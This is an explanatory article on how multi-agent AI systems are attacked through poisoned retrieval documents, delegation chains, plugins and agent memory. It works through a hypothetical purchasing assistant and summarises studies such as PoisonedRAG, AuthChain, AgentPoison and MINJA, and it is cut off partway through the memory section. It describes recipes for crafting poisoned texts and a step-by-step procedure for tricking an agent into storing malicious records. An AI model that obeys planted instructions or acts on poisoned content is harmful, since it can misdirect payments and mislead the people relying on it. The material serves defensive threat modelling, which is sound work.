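# Attacks on multi-agent AI systems through poisoned documents, delegation and plugins

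## How multi-agent systems retrieve, delegate and load plugins

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or code execution, to carry out a task. The model only produces text, so the software around it extracts the tool calls from that text, runs them and adds the results to the model's next input. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. A multi-agent system is several agents, usually with different tools and permissions, that pass tasks and results to one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes companies that already use such systems to schedule cloud operations, write code and manage financial workflows.

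Agents read a lot of text that their owners did not write, such as web pages, brochures, emails from strangers and the output of plugins. An outsider who writes some of this text can sometimes steer an agent that has much more authority than they do. The outsider might plant a document where an agent will look it up, exploit the way agents delegate work to one another, or publish a plugin that the owner installs.

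### One request through a purchasing assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company orders its supplies through a purchasing assistant. An employee types: "Check whether Halden's new toner cartridge meets our recycled-content rule. If it does, pay their open invoice and tell them we'll reorder."

The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task and decides which other agent acts next. The orchestrator passes the question about recycled content to a research agent. Delegation means that one agent hands a task to another, often along with the authority to do it.

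The research agent looks up the answer using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the system fetches relevant texts from a document store and gives them to the model along with the question. The document store here is a collection of catalogues, specification sheets, certificates and contracts. A retriever scores the stored texts by their similarity to the question and returns the k highest-scoring ones. Typically it turns the question and each text into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and then compares the lists. With k set to 5, the software pastes five passages into the model's input, and the model answers from them that the cartridge is 80% recycled and meets the rule.

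The orchestrator receives that answer and uses it to choose the next step. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the content that agents send back from the status reports, error messages and progress updates sent with it. Both affect that choice. If the research agent had reported that it could not open the certificate, the orchestrator would have looked for another agent that could.

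To read the invoice, the orchestrator calls a plugin, a third-party add-on that extends an agent. Plugins include skills (packaged written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task) and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol). The invoice plugin takes a PDF and returns the payee, account number and amount. The orchestrator passes these to a payment agent, which transfers the money. It also asks a mail agent to write to Halden.

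The employee wrote two sentences, but wrote almost none of the text that the payment agent uses to make the payment. Halden supplied the specification sheet and the invoice, and a software publisher supplied the code that read the account number.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The employee's question and the five retrieved passages reach the research agent's model as a single string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt and d is the outside data appended to it. Joining the two does nothing to keep instructions out of d. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the model's input as one flat stream of tokens, or word fragments. The model has to infer which parts of that stream carry authority.

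Older kinds of software can prevent data from being treated as instructions. Programmers can use parameterised queries to stop a database engine from interpreting a user's input as a command, whatever the input contains. Processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed in this way because they don't distinguish internally between data and instructions and only predict the next token.

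As a partial substitute, developers label each stretch of text with a role (system instructions, user message, tool output) and train the model not to follow instructions in tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activations to find out why the labels fail. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from these activations, using identical passages of web text that differed only in their role label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. In one model, the style outweighed the label, and the classifier put the probability of "user" at about 88% and of "tool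 output" at about 9%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal was reached) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but rewording experiments on a related attack also suggest that style matters, since success fell steeply when the researchers kept the argument and changed only the style.

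A model may follow instructions in the text it is processing even when no attacker put them there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) show a simulated email client whose only task is to summarise. When a colleague's friendly message asks for a confirmation, the model sends one. To measure this tendency, the researchers put a harmless question, such as what a group of crows is called, either among the instructions or in the text to be processed. Of the cases where the model answers the question when it is among the instructions, their separation score is the percentage where it doesn't answer when the question is in the text. A model that never followed instructions in the text would score 100%. Nine models scored between 13% and 73%.

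Those models are now old, so the trade-off is more interesting than the scores. Retraining raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered the question in only 50.0% of the cases where they were supposed to, down from 67.8%. Telling GPT-4 in its prompt which part was data raised its score from 21% to 95% without that loss, but it still carried out a request from the data in hundreds of cases.

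### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who knows all this hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, because a web page, an email, a code repository or a file in a document store can deliver the text, which can be invisible to human readers. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview. In the purchasing assistant, the equivalent is white text on the white background of Halden's specification sheet.

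A supplier can also put false information in a document without including any instructions to the model. A poisoned document is a text that an attacker places in a document store so that the retriever will return it and it will mislead the model. It must do both, and a false figure for recycled content is enough to mislead. Models may resist false content less than they resist commands. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attack text inside documents and reports that GPT-4o followed attempts to override its instructions in 30% of trials, while attempts to falsify content succeeded every time. Mean success rates ranged from 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. The documents were synthetic, so the differences between models are probably more useful to a buyer than the absolute rates.

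Current flagship models resist planted commands much better. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also reports a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

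*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on slightly older models. It reports on a public competition, run with several AI laboratories and two government institutes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. To win, they usually had to make the agent perform a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

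A 0.5% success rate is still a risk when an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and a supplier can upload a lot of files. Unlike most outside attackers, however, the contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they were trying to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of real incidents.

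By autumn 2026, human attackers rarely succeeded against some models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that strong automated attackers could still make models follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust on public tests. The attackers' goals in the 100 scenarios were arbitrary, mostly harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task. For the Gemini models, the researchers switched off the protections outside the model. They therefore measured whether a model obeys an attacker, and a deployed product might have stopped some of these attacks. System designers should still assume that a planted instruction will occasionally get through, and consider what it could do.

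### Hardy's compiler

The answer depends on the agent's authority, and this problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

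The compiler used its own permission to access that file on behalf of a customer who had no such permission. This made it a confused deputy, which is a program that someone misleads into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the operators granted the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities,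 single objects that each identify a file and authorise writing to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing records because the customer never had one.

The payment agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the company's authority to pay, and it takes the account number from an invoice that a supplier wrote. In systems with several agents, this confusion can also spread from one agent to another. Triedman and colleagues, who also draw the link to Hardy, assume that every agent is benign and describe how an attacker's request can enter through one agent and come out looking like that agent's own trusted report.

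David C thinks the comparison with Hardy's confused deputy understates the problem with language models. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a model "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the risk and the damage instead of waiting for a fix. He seems right about the model. But Hardy's remedy didn't require the compiler to judge requests better, and the software around a model can enforce limits too. For example, if a payment tool accepts only account numbers from the company's own supplier register, a confused agent can't use it to pay any other account.

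Poisoned documents, abused delegation and malicious plugins all let an attacker supply text or code that the victim's agent acts on with its own authority. The result is privilege escalation, which means getting an action performed that one's own permissions do not allow.

### Who can write, read and act

Whether this kind of attack can work in a given system depends largely on who can put text into which parts of it. For each part of the purchasing assistant, the table lists who can write to it, what it can read and what it can do. A "Yes" in the last column means that outside text reaches a part with the authority to act.

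| Component | Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can do | Does outside text meet authority here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Purchasing staff; suppliers, through an upload page | Nothing | Nothing by itself | No, but outside text enters here |
| Research agent | The orchestrator; suppliers, through retrieved documents | The whole document store, including rival suppliers' contracts | Search; report to the orchestrator | Yes: it can see confidential prices, and others act on its reports |
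| Orchestrator | Employees; every agent and plugin, through its replies | The request and all replies, status reports and errors | Call any agent or plugin and decide what to tell it | Yes: supplier text arrives inside the replies |
| Invoice-reading plugin | Its publisher, through code, instructions and updates; suppliers, through invoices | Invoices, and any other file that its account can open | Return invoice fields; run code on the company's server | Yes: outside code and outside text both run into the server's permissions |
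| Payment agent | The orchestrator; suppliers, through invoice fields | The ledger and the list of approved suppliers | Transfer up to €5,000 without human approval | Yes: it can move money |
| Mail agent | The orchestrator; anyone who knows the address | The purchasing mailbox | Send mail in the company's name | Yes: strangers' mail reaches an agent that can send company information out |

Text from a supplier can reach the payment agent even though no supplier can message it directly. The supplier writes an invoice, the plugin extracts fields from it, and the orchestrator includes those fields in its message to the payment agent. A diagram of the system would show only the arrow from the orchestrator, so a reviewer might well mark the input as internal. The table's second column has to name the people who wrote the original content, because a table that names only the neighbouring component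 will miss the most dangerous input.

The same table for another system takes an afternoon, perhaps longer if nobody is sure which accounts the agents run under.

1. List everything that puts text in front of a model or holds a credential. Include the places that people forget: memory, error messages, calendar entries, and the descriptions that plugins give of their own tools.
2. For each item, write down the people and organisations that can change its contents. The survey by Chu (2026), *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, has a useful checklist of parties: developer, operator, user, peer agent, supply-chain actor, and the environment, meaning whatever the agent reads from the world.
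3. Fill in the reading and acting columns from the actual credentials. A "read-only" research agent whose access key also permits deletion can delete.
4. Follow the text. Wherever component A sends text to component B, add A's writers to B's row, and repeat until no row changes.
5. Mark every row in which an outsider appears among the writers and the component can see or do something that the outsider could not.

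For each marked row, a sensible default is David C's estimate of the damage, which is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs from a public issue tracker, and a reviewing agent reads its summaries and merges the changes. Anyone with a free account can write to the tracker, so the coding agent gets a mark immediately. The reviewing agent seems safe at first because only the coding agent writes to it. Step 4 adds the general public to the reviewing agent's row, and that agent can change the product.

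Human approval belongs in the table too, with a note of what the approver sees. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show one agent's stated intention but hide that other agents will then call a payment service or alter a financial database. An employee who approves "settle Halden invoice" has not checked the account number unless the screen displays it.

### What the attacker controls, how long it lasts, who is harmed

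Poisoning a document requires the least of an attacker. Halden is already allowed to upload specification sheets, and in a system that searches the web, anyone with a website can do the equivalent. The document can then affect every employee whose question retrieves it, until somebody removes it from the store. Its text may persist even after that, since Greshake and colleagues point out that injected text can cause an application to copy it into memory. Chu, who classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm, considers this kind especially hard to catch because the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the harm begins with a normal read weeks later, and no single session contains evidence of both. The victims are the people who rely on the answers and rival suppliers who lose an order because of a false certificate.

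Attacks through delegation usually begin with hostile content in a file or web page that a low-ranking agent will read. The attack works only if that agent's report changes what the system does next. Control-flow hijacking means using hostile content to change which agent a multi-agent system calls next and what that agent is told to do. The attack normally ends with the task, but any payment made is not reversed, and code that an agent has run may leave something behind on the machine. The harm falls first on the user who made the request and on whatever that user's agents can reach, so a single successful attack can do more damage than a wrong answer would.

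To attack through a plugin, the attacker has to get the company to install something or take over a publisher the company already trusts. This is harder than uploading a PDF, but the attacker gains more. A malicious plugin is present for every task and every employee, and it may contain ordinary code that runs without having to manipulate a model. It can also lie dormant. Chu's slowest class includes harmful components that do nothing until a trigger occurs, possibly after thousands of sessions. And because the publisher supplies many customers, one bad update to the invoice reader would reach every company that accepts it, whereas Halden's doctored specification sheet reaches only the companies that buy from Halden.

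## How a poisoned document changes an answer

Suppose Halden's cartridge contains 30% recycled plastic, but Halden got the research agent to report 80%. Halden could upload files to the document store, but it couldn't read the other files there, send questions to the company's model or look inside the retriever. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker roughly this access and measured how often the attacker could choose the answer to a question.

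Poisoning is now the largest topic in RAG security research. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put it at 28.4% of the literature and explain it with the two conditions that Zou and colleagues worked out.

### How the retriever ranks texts

A typical retriever has two encoders, the neural networks that produce its lists of numbers, or embeddings. One encoder, f_Q, handles questions and the other, f_T, handles stored texts, although some retrievers use a single network for both. The retriever scores a stored text T against a question Q by comparing their embeddings:

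score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Sim is usually the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity also corrects for the overall size of the numbers. Zou and colleagues write E(Q; D) for the k highest-scoring texts in the store D.

The score reflects a text's subject and wording, not whether it is true, who wrote it or how many other texts contradict it. A new text gets into the top k whenever fewer than k other texts outscore it, so Halden's file competes only with the few documents that discuss the same cartridge, no matter how many files cover other products.

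### Two conditions for a poisoned text

The attacker picks M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, chooses a false answer Rᵢ for each, and plants N texts per question. Zou and colleagues call the set of all planted texts Γ and state the attacker's problem as an optimization:

choose Γ to maximise (1/M) · Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer to question i and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. The retriever chooses from D ∪ Γ, the store containing both the genuine and the planted texts.

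The standard way to solve such a problem is to calculate how each small change to a planted text would change the model's output, and then to make the changes that help. This attacker can't do that without the model's internal parameters. Even with them, the calculation would be expensive, and a text tuned to one model might not work on another. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the full problem with two conditions that each planted text P should meet:

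- **Retrieval condition.** P is among the k texts that the retriever returns for the target question.
- **Generation condition.** The model gives the false answer when P is the only text in front of it.

The second condition is stated for P alone because the attacker doesn't know which genuine texts will appear beside it. The researchers assumed that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

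The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question resembles it so closely that it will almost certainly reach the top k, but it contains no answer. A fluent passage that gives a false answer may differ so much from the question's wording that the retriever ranks it below the top k. Zou and colleagues avoid this trade-off by joining two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the text retrieved and I carries the false answer.

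The attacker first asks an ordinary language model to write I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then tests the passage by giving a model only that passage and the question. If the model doesn't produce the false answer, the attacker asks for another passage. This took between one and three requests on average.

How the attacker writes S depends on what they know about the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, so S is a copy of the question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters. They start with the question and swap words to increase Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I)), which takes about 26 seconds per text. The white-box setting is realistic because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. The attacker can't see the company's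 model or its documents in either setting.

### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of questions. Natural Questions and HotpotQA have document stores taken from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has one taken from web pages. The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, used GPT-4 to invent a wrong answer to each question, and checked by hand that it differed from the right one. They planted five texts per question, set k to 5 and tested eight language models. Without an attack, their default model, Google's PaLM 2, correctly answered 70% of the Natural Questions items, 80% of the HotpotQA items and 83% of the MS-MARCO items.

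In the black-box setting, the attack on PaLM 2 succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections, respectively. Across all eight models, success on these collections ranged from 88% to 99%. The models, which included GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates don't predict how often the attack would succeed on a current model.

A buyer can infer almost nothing about the answer to a particular question from knowing that 99.9998% of a store's texts are genuine. The store for Natural Questions holds 2,681,468 genuine texts, yet five texts planted for a question filled, on average, 96% of the five places in the model's input. For all five to get in, the lowest-scoring planted text has to score higher than the best genuine one, and here it nearly always did. A larger store gave no real protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack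 succeeded 95%, 100% and 94% of the time on the three sets of questions.

The scoring rule slightly overstated the attack's success because it counted any reply that contained the false answer. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions themselves, they put success at 92% instead of 97%. In one reply, the model attributed the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. The planted passage had contained the same qualification, presumably because the model that wrote it tended to avoid stating falsehoods outright.

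The researchers instructed the model to answer from the supplied passages and to say it didn't know if they didn't contain the answer. Developers of RAG systems commonly want this because they built the system to draw on documents rather than the model's memory. But a model that repeats a planted figure is then following the developer's instructions. Because a false figure isn't a command, training models to ignore commands in documents won't fix this.

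Access to the retriever did not make the attack more successful with PaLM 2. White-box attacks, which have that access, succeeded 97%, 94% and 90% of the time on the three collections. Black-box attacks did at least as well on each, even though the white-box attacks got at least as many planted texts retrieved. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping words in the white-box texts slightly damaged their meaning, and that the question copied into the black-box texts also helps produce the false answer. A company therefore gains little by keeping its choice of retriever secret.

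### What happens when one part is missing

If both conditions are necessary, a text that meets only one should fail. Zou and colleagues compared their attack with several others, including each half of their own text used alone. The table gives the attack success rate with PaLM 2 and, after the slash, the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
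|---|---|---|---|
| Question and false passage | 97% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 91% / 89% |
| Question alone | 3% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| False passage alone | 69% / 48% | 100% / 99% | 57% / 36% |
| Command to give the false answer, including the question | 62% / 73% | 93% / 99% | 71% / 75% |
| Meaningless text tuned to the retriever | 1% / 99% | 1% / 100% | 3% / 97% |
| Text tuned to a model, ignoring the retriever | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |

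The rows where texts were retrieved almost perfectly but contained no false answer support the generation condition. On Natural Questions, copies of the question filled every retrieval slot, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The last row supports the retrieval condition, because its texts never reached the model.

On HotpotQA, the false passage succeeded every time on its own, so adding the question did not improve the attack. The passage already met the retrieval condition, taking 99% of the places in the retrieved results. HotpotQA's questions tend to name several people, places or works, and a passage that answers one probably has to repeat those names. An attack must still meet the conditions, but it sometimes doesn't need a separate retrieval part to do so.

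A question about Halden's toner cartridge is likely to resemble HotpotQA's questions in this respect. It contains a company name, a product and a property, and any specification sheet for that product will contain all three, so Halden may only have to change a number on the sheet. A check for copied questions would then miss the altered sheet, and it would flag every honest product sheet that includes a list of frequently asked questions.

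### Questions the attacker did not foresee

Employees won't phrase their questions exactly as the attacker expected. Zou and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to reword each target question five times while leaving the planted texts unchanged. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. An attacker who guesses a question's topic but not its wording therefore loses relatively little.

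The attack had almost no effect on unrelated questions. In the black-box setting, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions, and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack hard to notice. A company that tests its assistant with a random sample of questions will probably see normal accuracy, even if the assistant gives a false answer every time someone asks about one supplier's products.

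Zou and colleagues also attacked a simple agent that decides what to search for and when it has read enough. It gave the attacker's chosen answer less often, 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three collections. They don't explain the drop, but an agent that writes its own search queries may move away from the wording the attacker prepared for, and it can search again after a doubtful result.

### How many planted texts it takes

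The main experiment used five planted texts and five places, so the model often saw no genuine text on the subject. Five passages that agree with one another and have no opposition are a much easier case for the attacker than one false passage among four true ones. Zou and colleagues therefore varied the number of planted texts among the five that the model read. These are the black-box success rates:

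| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row is the most worrying, because the attack succeeded about half the time even with four genuine texts present. Those texts may not have contained much that contradicted the false one. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from Natural Questions, searched a store with no planted texts, and used a language model to judge which of the top five results were relevant. For most questions, fewer than three were. The others were on a similar subject but didn't help answer the question, so a single false text is often retrieved alongside only one or two relevant true ones.

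Changing k has the effect this table suggests. With N = 5, success stayed high for every k up to 5, because planted texts filled nearly every place. As k rose further, genuine texts had to fill the additional places, and success fell, but slowly. At k = 50, planted texts made up only about a tenth of what the model read, and the black-box attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

With k fixed at 5, success rose as N increased to 5 and then levelled off, because only five texts are retrieved. An attacker can counter a larger k by planting more texts, and Zou and colleagues found that success rose again with N at k = 50. Planting more takes little effort for a supplier with an upload page, although a human would spot twenty near-identical files about one cartridge more easily than a single file.

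### One document is enough

Two groups have tried to make the attack work with a single planted text. Zhang and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG succeeds only if the planted texts outnumber those that give the correct answer, but their own results don't fully support this. They cut PoisonedRAG to one text per question, kept k at 5 and tested four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o mini. The black-box version was weaker than with five texts, but it still succeeded between 52% and 83% of the time.

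Their alternative, CorruptRAG, also begins with a copy of the question. The rest of the text describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest information, which gives the model a reason to disregard the genuine documents beside it. The attacker must know the correct answer to write this, which is no obstacle for Halden. In a second version, a language model rewrites these statements as a flowing passage, so that the attack also works on related questions about the same fact.

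Across the three collections and four models, the two versions succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time. One text is about 0.4 per million of those in the Natural Questions store. Success also stayed about the same when k rose from 5 to 30, whereas PoisonedRAG had weakened at high k. The likely reason is that extra genuine texts don't help much when the prompt also includes a claim that their answer is obsolete.

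Zhang and colleagues also planted a single text that commanded the model to give the false answer. This command worked better than the single PoisonedRAG text with every model and collection, although PoisonedRAG's false passages had worked better than commands in the experiments with five texts. Much of PoisonedRAG's strength seems to come from repetition. However, automated checks recognise commands far more easily than false claims that a fact has changed.

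*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes why a crude single substitution can fail. In its example, the answer to a question is Kosovo, and the attacker edits one document to name Nagorno-Karabakh instead. This can fail because several other retrieved documents mention Kosovo, the model already associates the events with Kosovo from its training, and a question pasted into the middle of a document looks out of place.

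The AuthChain method deals with these problems in turn. It first identifies what the question asks for, the people and things it mentions, and how they are connected. One language model drafts a passage that covers all of these, a second checks for anything missing, and a third revises the draft. The result is a self-contained argument for the false answer, while most genuine documents contain only a fragment of the true one. AuthChain then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date to counter what the target model learned in training.

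With one planted text and five texts retrieved per question (k = 5), AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions, averaged over six models. These rates were 21.7 to 36.7 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's when it was also limited to one text. AuthChain's text reads more naturally than PoisonedRAG's because it doesn't copy the question, and the retriever returned it almost as often.

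Both methods imitate what honest suppliers do. A real revised specification sheet also states that it replaces an earlier version, gives a new figure, and cites a laboratory and a date. Neither a model nor a human reader can tell from the words alone whether Halden's revision is true. They would have to contact the laboratory or check who was entitled to change the figure.

### Newer models

Most of the evidence on false content comes from models that companies have since replaced. Chang and colleagues averaged results across six models, the newest of which was DeepSeek-V3-0324, from March 2025. Because the other five are older, the average is a poor guide to how well DeepSeek resists. In the more recent tests in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks succeeded far less often against Claude Sonnet 5 than against a small open model. The choice of model matters, and attacks that were almost certain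 to succeed in 2023 may not work as well against every system today.

Newer models may improve less on a company's private documents than on these tests, because most of the test questions concern public facts. A model that learned those facts in training can detect when a passage contradicts them, but it won't have learned how much recycled material is in a cartridge launched last month. It could still detect that two documents disagree and report the conflict to the employee, if the retriever returns both and the developer has instructed the model to do so.

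### True facts in a misleading tone

An attacker might also change how much work an agent does before it answers, without altering any stated fact. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) start from the idea that agents imitate the tone of what they read. They used a language model to rewrite retrieved documents in two styles. The first is full of doubt and calls for further checking, which should trap an agent in needless searches. The second presents everything as settled, so that the agent stops too early.

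In the purchasing assistant example, Halden could use the second style in a specification sheet that gives the true figure of 30% and adds that buyers universally accept the cartridge as compliant. An agent that adopts this confidence might never look up the company's 50% rule.

Zhou and Wang placed one rewritten document among the five that the agent received. They tested the doubtful style on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Accuracy barely changed, but the number of tokens processed rose from 2,100 to 4,300 in a basic agent and from 4,500 to 13,100 in an agent that criticises its own drafts. The attack makes answers slower and more expensive, which a company that monitors only accuracy would miss.

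In a test of the confident style, agents running Qwen3-32B, an open model also from 2025, had to verify a set of claims. The basic agent's accuracy fell from 72% to 55%, and it used slightly fewer tokens. Agents with more elaborate reasoning procedures lost about as much accuracy.

This is the weakest evidence on poisoning in this section. The researchers gave the rewritten document directly to the agent, so they didn't test the retrieval condition. Their main results cover only one model and one collection for each style, which can't support their claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to the doubtful style. They also write that tone may do slightly less damage than an open command to reason badly, but in their table it does more damage in all six comparisons. In an appendix, they promise details "once the experiments are finalized".

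The claim that the facts stay true is also doubtful. A rewritten biography may keep the correct date of birth, but if it adds that the records behind that date are fragmentary, that is a new, false factual claim. The same is true of Halden's statement about what buyers accept. A reviewer who compares only names, dates and figures with the original would approve both documents. To catch the change, the reviewer would also have to check each document's statements about the strength of its evidence.

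## How retrieved text becomes an action and spreads between agents

A false figure on a specification sheet does limited harm if a person reads the answer and then decides what to do. In the purchasing assistant, the orchestrator reads the answer first and has the payment agent pay the invoice. Halden's sheet doesn't mention payment, but the false figure leads to one because the employee's instruction was to pay if the cartridge met the rule.

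The assistant sends the same answer to the mail agent, which promises Halden a reorder. If the assistant also keeps notes on its finished work, it saves the answer in memory, where the answer can affect later requests.

### Planted examples in an agent's memory

Many agents store each past task as a request paired with the steps the agent took. When a new request arrives, the retriever finds the most similar old requests, and the software shows those pairs to the model as worked examples. Models tend to imitate examples, so a poisoned entry can lead the model to take a harmful action by demonstrating it, even if the entry states no false facts.

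In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed such entries for an attacker who can add a few records to the store and has a copy of the retriever's encoder. The attacker chooses a short trigger phrase in advance, and each planted record pairs an ordinary request containing that phrase with a harmful action. A later request containing the phrase should retrieve the planted records. The agent handles all other requests normally.

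The researchers search for a trigger x that solves this problem:

minimise L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

L_uni falls as the embeddings of requests containing the trigger move away from those of ordinary requests, and L_cpt falls as the embeddings of triggered requests move closer to one another. Minimizing both puts triggered requests in a separate region of the embedding space, where the planted records are their nearest neighbours. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_tar is low when the model is likely to take the harmful action, L_coh is low when the request reads naturally, and each η is the upper limit on one of these two terms. The search replaces one word fragment of the trigger at a time and keeps the replacements that help.

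Chen and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-3.5 or LLaMA 3. They planted 20 records among 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 for an agent that queries health records. On average, every record the retriever returned was a planted one in 81.2% of tests, and the attack achieved its final harmful effect in 62.6%. The average attack success rate above 80% in their abstract is the retrieval figure. The abstract also gives the poisoned share of the store as less than 0.1%, which is correct for the driving and question-answering agents, but the share was nearly 0.3% for the health records agent.

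Even 62.6% may be too high, because the end-to-end measure probably counts some ordinary mistakes as successes. In one set-up of the question-answering agent, it gave a rival attack a success rate of 45.1%, although that attack filled the search results with its own records in only 1.2% of tests and never produced the target action in those tests. The agent answered only 51% of questions correctly without any attack. The retrieval results are more convincing. A single planted record still achieved a retrieval success rate of 62.0%, and average accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

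The attacker must also get the trigger phrase into someone else's request. Halden might do this by putting it in an order reference that employees copy, but the researchers inserted the phrase themselves and didn't test whether a victim would.

### Poisoning memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need for a trigger and for write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies, and the agent itself writes the malicious records.

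Suppose someone with an employee's account wants questions about a rival's cartridge to lead to Halden's:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the rival's cartridge and adds a note claiming that Halden's product has replaced it.
2. The agent repeats this substitution at the start of its reasoning and continues with Halden's product. The software saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The retriever supplies the earlier record as an example, so the agent makes the same substitution with less prompting.
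4. After four or five rounds of shortening, no note remains. The memory now contains a normal question about the rival's cartridge, followed by reasoning that switches to Halden's.
5. A colleague asks about the rival's cartridge, and the agent imitates that record.

Some agents save a record only if the user is satisfied with the result. This doesn't help much when the user is the attacker.

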